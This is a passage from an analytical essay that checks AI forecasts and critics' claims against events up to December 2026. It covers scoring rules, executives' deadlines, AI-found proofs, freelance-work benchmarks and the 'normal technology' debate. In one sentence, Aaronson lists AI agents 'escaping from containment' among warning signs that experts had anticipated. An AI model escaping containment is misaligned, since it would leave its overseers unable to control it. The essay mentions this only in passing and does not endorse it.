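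METR's estimate is too uncertain to support so much confidence. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out that METR's figure ranged from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR also thought that growth in computing power could not account for the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this.

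A critic could reasonably complain that Kokotajlo moved his date about three years later and then most of the way back in under two years. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and hiding the old dates would be worse. But anyone planning around the latest date should expect him to change it again.

### Deadlines set by executives

Company leaders tend to give dates without probabilities. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had settled five of them by September. The prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four misses were Hinton's prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete, Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's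 that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

One out of five is a poor score, but the Ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average. It also counts a prediction that came true a few months late as a miss. Todd suggests reading an executive's "six months" as six to eighteen months. That correction would have worked well recently, but it is generous to executives, and the difference between six months and eighteen matters to an investor who needs to know whether a product will exist next year.

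Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that events will clearly refute this by the middle of that year. It also notes that Anthropic has not made clear how likely it considers this outcome, since only some of its statements suggest a probability above 50 percent.

Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman set the other deadline in February 2026, when he told the Financial Times that AI would reach human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers. In an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the law researcher Michael Davis mocked this as a "death knell for white-collar workers" and paraphrased it as the end of their jobs.

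Suleyman's window runs from February to August 2027, so nobody can say yet that his prediction was wrong. Davis's paraphrase and Suleyman's own words need different tests, because a machine could match a lawyer at most legal tasks while law firms went on hiring. The same distinction between tasks and occupations separated the researchers' answers by 69 years. Davis notes that Suleyman expects doctors to keep their jobs and spend more time caring for patients. A fair test would need a list of tasks chosen now, because supporters choosing them afterwards would almost certainly pick ones that proved him right. In August 2027, professionals and AI would do those tasks, and people who didn't know who had done the work would mark the results.

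### The critics' own predictions

Critics rarely call their statements forecasts, but several of them can be checked.

| Critic | Statement | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Digital computers will make little further progress at translation, games and recognising patterns | Looked right for years, then wrong |
| Searle, 1980, as Armstrong and colleagues read him | Programs built from labelled symbols and logical rules will not succeed | Right |
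| Lanier, 2000 | Computers will not take over from people around 2020 | Right |
| Carrico, 2007 | The chance of people deliberately building the AI that singularitarians expect is close to zero | Open, with no deadline, and much less plausible than in 2007 |
| Bender and Koller, 2020 | A system that learns only from text could not advise someone facing a bear | Wrong about the advice, though chatbots had far more to learn from than the octopus |
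| Marcus, on a July 2025 forecast | Eric Schmidt's prediction about AI in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | Wrong by autumn 2026 |
| Lindsay, 2025 | The chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or 2041 is approximately zero | Open |
| deBoer, 2026 | AI will not seriously disrupt the US economy before 14 February 2029 | Open, and so far on course |
| Marcus, 2026 | Human extinction from AI by 2030 is a fantasy | Open |

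Todd is the source for Marcus's remark about Schmidt, the former head of Google. These predictions are not a representative sample, since nobody has searched for critics' predictions as thoroughly as Armstrong's colleagues searched for forecasters'. Still, the critics have done worst when they said a machine would be unable to do a particular thing, and better when they doubted that society would change quickly. Todd's comparison shows much the same pattern among forecasters.

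The table also shows that few critics set a date of their own. Lanier took his from the people he was attacking. DeBoer is the main exception, because he specified what would make him lose and when. A critic who says "never" also risks being proved wrong, since one working machine would refute the claim.

### Keeping score

Two people can make the same correct prediction and still deserve different amounts of credit, because one was more confident. Forecasters therefore use scoring rules that take into account the probability each person assigned.

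The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. A forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 if the event does not happen and 0.9801 if it does.

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened, so lower is again better. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.69 whether or not the event happens. A forecast of 1 percent scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 4.61 if it does.

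Suppose that a forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 50 percent chance, and a critic gives each of them 1 percent.

| Milestones that happen | Forecaster's Brier score | Critic's Brier score | Forecaster's logarithmic score | Critic's logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.098 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.294 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

If two milestones happen, the critic wins on the Brier score and loses on the logarithmic score. If three happen, the critic loses on both. The results differ at two because the Brier penalty for a mistake never exceeds 1, so forecasts of "one in a hundred" and "one in a billion" are penalized almost equally when the event happens. The logarithmic penalty keeps growing as the forecast probability approaches zero, and it is infinite for someone who said the event was impossible.

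Which rule to prefer depends on how the predictions are used. The critic, who got eight out of ten right, was the better guide for someone who wanted to know whether most of the milestones would happen, but not for someone who had to prepare for the two that did. If the milestones are independent, a person whose 1 percent estimates were accurate would see two or more of the ten happen only about once in 235 tries. This is therefore strong evidence that the critic's estimates were too low, even though the critic has the better Brier score.

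The forecaster also did poorly. Only 20 percent of these milestones happened, so the forecaster's probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the events occurred. Someone who gave each milestone a 20 percent chance would have beaten both predictors on both scoring rules, with scores of 0.16 and 0.50.

AI milestones are not independent, because one breakthrough can bring several at once. Critics can fairly object that ten correct predictions about related milestones may amount to little more than one lucky guess about the speed of progress, but they should then accept that ten wrong ones would be equally weak evidence against a forecaster.

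Forecasters also score badly when they give a low probability to something that happens. If the September solution holds up, Todd's 7 percent forecast for the mathematical breakthrough earns a penalty of 2.66 on the logarithmic score, nearly four times the penalty for a forecast of 50 percent. The "AI 2027" team's August 2026 forecast, made with a newer model, did even worse if METR is right, because it gave the speed-up a probability of less than 4 percent.

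Lindsay's "approximately zero" could earn him an almost perfect score if 2041 comes without AGI, but being less sure would lower that score very little. Saying 10 percent instead of 1 percent worsens the logarithmic score by about 0.1 if the event never happens and improves it by 2.3 if it does. A critic should therefore say 1 percent instead of 10 only if the real chance is below about 4 percent, and very few critics have offered evidence that precise.

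## What AI systems have done and how the critics have answered

AI's progress in mathematics surprised both sceptics and enthusiasts in 2026. On 1 September the computer scientist Bill Gasarch told his co-blogger, Lance Fortnow, that he would write about AI and mathematics once AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven each carrying a $1 million reward. They agreed that this might take a while. A week later OpenAI announced that it had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) also admitted that his suggestion in May that such results might stay rare "did not age well".

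### The proofs of autumn 2026

The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the batch in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model solved 63 percent of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27 percent, so it fully solved roughly 6 percent of the problems it tried. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal for new mathematics. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

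About 42 percent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check step by step. Readers of such a proof only need to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Armstrong and colleagues had chosen this problem in 2014 as their example of one that needed a new insight.

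### Switches and rules

The easiest result to explain is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI announced on 26 October. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, describes the puzzle behind it. You have a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and you satisfy it by putting at least one of the three in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules at once. Ten switches allow about 1,000 settings, and a few hundred allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling can be put in this form.

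Researchers had found ways to avoid trying every setting, but the time still grew exponentially. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it always would. They hypothesized that every method needs time of at least 2^(cn) for n switches, where c is some fixed number greater than zero. If c were 0.1, for example, every ten extra switches would double the minimum time.

Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constant factors, the exponent per switch for n switches is log log n divided by the square root of log n. With logarithms to base 2, that is 4/4, or 1, for 65,536 switches and 8/16, or one half, for 2^256 switches. The exponent falls towards zero extremely slowly, but with enough switches it drops below any proposed value of c, so the hypothesis is false.

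OpenAI's method will not help anyone design a chip. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, which no computer could store. He also confirmed that the statement OpenAI checked in Lean is the intended one, with a slightly weaker bound. The refutation matters to theorists because they assumed the hypothesis in many of their results showing that other problems are hard. Those results have lost their support, though they may still be true. The method gives nothing new for some other famous problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, and the question of P versus NP remains open.

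Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable. He and several colleagues prepared a clearer one before the release, and two other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

### Freelance work and the wider economy

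Software can check a proof but not most paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on some of that work, using real freelance projects that people had been paid to do. Judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the human professional's. The score is the share of projects that pass, so an agent gets no credit for a job that is nearly good enough. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

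An AI that fails more than half its projects can still be worth trying. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $10 and checking it costs $100. A client who tries the AI first spends $110, plus $500 for the freelancer if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, the average bill is about $598, so hiring the freelancer directly is cheaper. At 21 percent the average is $505, still slightly more than the freelancer alone, and at 41.3 percent it is about $404. With these invented prices, the roughly eightfold improvement from 2.5 to 21 percent would not change the client's decision, but the further doubling to 41.3 percent would.

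The economic figures have moved much less than the index. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the accompanying stock market boom. The effect is small for such a large investment because companies spend most of the money on imports, and it comes from building the machines rather than using them. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

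*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's survey of companies' AI use, published in August, found that 37 percent reported any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. A company that saved $1,000 counts as much as one that saved $1 billion, so the savings could have grown while the share stayed flat. But even a tiny effect would have counted, and most companies did not report one. The survey appeared before the autumn's models, so we will need the next one to see whether they made a difference.

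The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on whether AI speeds up the work of the people who build AI, which neither Furman nor McKinsey tested. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind looked for this effect directly and found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability rose at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

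Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. The October report is better evidence because it included measurements and was less flattering to the company. Kavukcuoglu may also have been counting any useful help from AI as self-improvement, which would make the two accounts compatible. METR's estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic conflicts with the October report, but the two companies may differ.

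A large gain in one task can produce a small gain overall. In *VET*, Morris (2026) cites Amdahl's Law, the principle that the speed of a whole process is limited by the parts that haven't been sped up. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of the time in an AI research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 64 percent as long, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project could go only about 1.7 times as fast unless AI also cut the time spent choosing experiments or waiting for them to run.

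### "AI as Normal Technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examine the gap between what AI can do and what it has changed. They use "normal" to reject the idea of AI as a separate species, whether it is expected to save people or to kill them. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

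Their case depends on separating three steps that predictions often combine. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn the methods into products, and people and organisations learn to use the products. The last step is usually the slowest, because firms have to reorganise their work, the product has to become cheap and reliable, and regulators and unions may object. Electricity took decades to raise productivity for such reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too.

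Morris notes that driverless cars spread far more slowly than people predicted, even after their safety record had overtaken that of human drivers. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure.

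In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* and announced a book for 2027. They said that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also warned that readers who had adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might not quite understand it. The warning is consistent with their thesis, which is about how technology spreads and does not depend on whether one model is good. For the same reason, the proofs of autumn 2026 do not refute it.

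Critics have attacked the essay from opposite directions. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, and do it better. If it will, theahura considers it almost a tautology that no jobs will be left. That does not quite follow, because people sometimes want a human to do the work. Computers have played chess better than any person for decades, but the best human players still earn a living from it. Still, theahura is right that earlier technologies are a poor guide to an AI that could do everything, because the workers they displaced could always move to work the machines couldn't do.

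Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, makes a more practical objection. She groups public talk about AI into hype, doom, denial and normalcy, and thinks normalcy could leave people unprepared. As evidence that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies did, she cites its results in mathematics, a model called Mythos that Anthropic held back because it had found so many serious security flaws, and the very rapid adoption of AI by programmers. These are strong examples of capability, but only the last is about adoption, and programmers are unusually easy to win over because they like new tools and can test the results.

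In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the education technology writer Watters (2026) objects that calling AI normal makes it sound inevitable. She sees the word as part of an old story in which technology always moves towards progress and everyone has to adapt. Carrico made much the same complaint about "progress", and it is a fair warning about the word. But Narayanan and Kapoor list regulators, unions and public resistance among the reasons for delay, so their account leaves people more say than a story of inevitable progress would.

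So far, the economic figures are about what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. But many of their opponents also expected a delay, so the figures don't yet favour either side much. AI companies are a better test because they face few of the obstacles that slow everyone else down. If AI doesn't speed up even their work over the next few years, the case that AI is a normal technology will be much stronger.

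### A political theory paper in one morning

Critics in the humanities might reasonably doubt that success at mathematics tells us anything about their own work. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, whom deBoer had attacked in 2025, tested AI on political theory, which is closer to that work. The Irish Times' *The inconvenient truth about artificial intelligence* describes how he spent one morning getting Claude to write a paper in the field. The paper argues that Tocqueville and Mill feared concentrated control over the conditions in which people think, and that AI companies are the fullest realisation of it yet.

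Mounk judged that a serious journal could publish the paper with minor revisions. He conceded that someone would need to check the references and that the paper was not strikingly original, but added that most academic papers aren't either.

This is suggestive evidence, but Mounk was a poor choice of judge because he knew who had written the paper and had spent the morning working on it. A proper test would mix twenty papers like this one with twenty by political theorists and send them all to referees without saying which were which. It would also record how many drafts Mounk or anyone else had thrown away.

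Part of the critics' case doesn't depend on how well AI systems perform. In February 2026, Bender told humanities scholars that sellers of AI want them to believe that only the text matters, when the real work lies in how people make meaning together. On her view, a paper doesn't contribute to a conversation if nobody meant what it says. But journals and hiring committees mostly judge the text, and if they can't tell such a paper from one that a person meant, the humanities have a practical problem whether or not Bender is right about meaning.

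Scholars also disagree about whether AI is useful in their own work. In the same lecture, Bender quoted the art historians Drimmer and Nygren, who wrote in 2025 that AI's only benefit to research in their field had been to show "how poorly equipped" it was. Lee Vinsel, who invented the word "criti-hype", told a conference of intellectual historians in November 2026 that by now "we KNOW" AI tools are useful for historical research. His talk, published in How to Think About Technology as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), describes colleagues who use the tools to study slavery and popular culture. Art historians may have less use for them, but models also improved in the year and a half between the two statements, which probably explains some of the difference.

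Vinsel has not become an enthusiast. He calls AI adoption boring, since a few colleagues try it, others watch, and most wait until the benefits are obvious. He also thinks hype matters less than many critics suppose, because people trust their own experience more and stop using what doesn't work. He acknowledges an exception when managers force a tool on their staff. He jokes that there is too much "Journal of Critical What Sam Altman Ate for Breakfast Studies", which is a little unkind to the scholars who read Altman closely, but partly fair.

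The Irish Times accuses sceptics of defending words such as "thinking" and "understanding" that they never properly examined. This criticism is unfair to Dreyfus and Searle, whose work focused on these concepts, but fairer to people who just repeat a slogan.

### Who changed their minds

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, recalls that twenty years ago he and even his most sceptical colleagues expected warning signs, such as AI agents escaping from containment or solving Millennium problems, and said they would take AI seriously when these appeared. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) thinks those signs have now appeared and scorns people who respond to each one by demanding another, which he calls a "shell game".

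Sceptics sometimes have a good reason to change the test. Many people thought a machine would need general intelligence to win at chess, but Deep Blue won without it. The change is suspicious when they name the new test only after a machine has passed the old one.

In 2022, Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were far from an AI that could fill in the details of one of his papers and verify the proof. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits he "failed to imagine" that within five years AI would find the proofs as well. He no longer tries to predict what AI will prove next, but he still believes that settling P versus NP will take techniques that AI won't find by itself.

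Gary Marcus has revised his view of what AI can do in mathematics but not his conclusion about AGI. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, published the day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) complained that the company had not explained its method. He wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever trick that works only where software can check the answers. He also objected that nobody knew the failure rate, although Fortnow reported that same day that the model had solved under 10 percent of its problems.

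When Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* He then stressed that a brilliant mathematician had guided the AI for months, and the result ran to 250,000 pages and had not yet taught anyone a general lesson. He concluded that AGI had not arrived, because AGI would not have needed Alpöge. This reasoning is sound for that proof, but it doesn't apply to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, where Claude found the central idea without help.

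Marcus's distinction between checkable and uncheckable work is his most useful contribution. He has also long argued that neural networks should be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning, and Lean is a symbolic system. If OpenAI's model used Lean to search for proofs, and not just to confirm them afterwards, Marcus could fairly say that part of his advice had worked.

Bender, Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Aaronson used it ironically in his headline about the Riemann Hypothesis, and many readers took him literally and scolded him for insulting the machines. Bender and her co-author Margaret Mitchell both published updates on the phrase in 2026. People now disagree about what the comparison meant, so Salvaggio (2026) closely reread the 2021 text in *🎯🦜*. If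 the phrase meant that language models could never discover anything, it was wrong, but 17.4 million lines of Lean do not settle the narrower claim that the models do not understand what they write.

Watters still denies that AI works as advertised, and adds that it is a serious problem for society "regardless of whether it 'works' or doesn't." Morris thinks such critics contradict themselves when they call AI useless and also worry that people will adopt it too fast, but the two complaints are consistent, because a bad product can do a lot of damage if enough people buy it. Watters would have more trouble explaining why a useless product's results keep improving when judges compare its work with that of professionals.

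### From "cannot" to "should not"

The objections that attracted most attention in the autumn did not deny that AI could do the work. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It had more than 7,000 signatures a week later. *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (Pachter, 2026) quotes the declaration as saying that mathematics exists for "conceptual understanding and insight", but that the companies rush out solutions without proper explanations or credit to earlier work. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist, agreed, but added that mathematicians had themselves neglected both understanding and their students.

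Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what mathematicians mean by understanding has always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that nobody can fully absorb, and he expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's work in the same way.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports both the medallists and Nguyen. Impagliazzo couldn't read it in the form he received, which is what the medallists had complained about. But people had simplified it within days, as Nguyen would have predicted. The Riemann proof will be much harder to interpret, because it is many times longer than the difficult human proofs Nguyen had in mind.

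A group called the Association for Human Mathematics went further and condemned the October release because "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, makes a good joke of this by imagining G. H. Hardy saying it to Ramanujan, the self-taught genius who sent him theorems from India. But Ramanujan's letter was a few pages long, and OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in one night. Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, on that night: "They have annihilated my field of research." The correctness of the proofs does not answer his complaint.

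Most of these mathematicians had never said that AI couldn't do mathematics, so they weren't abandoning an earlier claim. The shift from "cannot" to "should not" is easier to see in the debate as a whole than in any one critic. Weizenbaum had already made the "should not" argument in 1976, and Bender and Watters make both arguments at once. Bender says that each refusal to use AI makes the next one easier, which is campaign advice that doesn't depend on how well the product works.

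She also worries that useful programs that predict protein shapes make chatbots harder to criticise, because people call both "AI". That complaint is reasonable for protein models, which are specialised scientific tools, but it would not apply to the Riemann proof, because Alpöge used Claude, the same family of models that powers the chatbot.

The Princeton computer scientist Braverman accepts everything AI has achieved, but in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) he complains that his colleagues keep asking what will happen to mathematics, as if they were spectators. He wants them to decide what they want to happen, including which mathematics is worth doing. Carrico made nearly the same objection in 2007 to sentences in which technology "will lead" somewhere by itself. Braverman's version suggests that Carrico's best point never depended on his claim that superintelligence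 was close to impossible.

### Which older claims survive

The table sorts some of the critics' claims by how they stand in December 2026.

| Older claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Digital computers cannot tell promising approaches from hopeless ones in open-ended problems (Dreyfus) | Overtaken | AI has solved hundreds of problems that defeated specialists |
| A language model can only rearrange what people have already written (a common reading of "stochastic parrots") | Overtaken | Nobody had written the proofs |
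| Chatbots are no use for serious scholarship (Drimmer and Nygren, for art history) | Mostly overtaken | Historians now use them, though art history may differ |
| A machine can succeed without understanding anything (Searle, Bender) | Untouched | Better performance is compatible with it |
| People should not give some decisions to machines, however accurate (Weizenbaum) | Untouched | It concerns what people owe one another |
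| Futurist language hides who makes the decisions (Carrico) | Untouched | It is about wording, and Braverman now makes a similar point |
| Enlarging language models will not produce superintelligence (Newport) | Undecided | The models have improved greatly, but companies have changed their methods as well as their size |
| AI succeeds only where software can check the answer (a possibility Marcus raised) | Undecided, but weaker | Judges assess the freelance projects, and scores have risen sharply |
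| AI will change society slowly (Narayanan and Kapoor, deBoer) | Undecided | Profits and productivity have barely moved, but most of the new models are months old |
| Fear of extinction distracts people from present harms (O'Sullivan, Bender and Hanna) | Undecided, but weaker | See below |

On the last of these, Morris cites a 2025 study by Hoes and Gilardi, who found that stories about AI doom made people more afraid of extinction but did not seem to make them less concerned about AI's other risks. O'Sullivan's account of distraction lacked evidence of this kind, and these findings count against it. But the study was about the public, and he was mainly worried about legislators, who have limited time for hearings.

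Researchers could easily investigate Marcus's possibility further by separating the projects in the Remote Labor Index that have an objective test, such as a program that must run, from those that depend on taste, such as a logo or a film trailer. If nearly all the improvement came from the first group, he would have been largely right about where AI's abilities stop. If scores for logos rose as quickly as scores for programs, he would need a different explanation for what AI still can't do.
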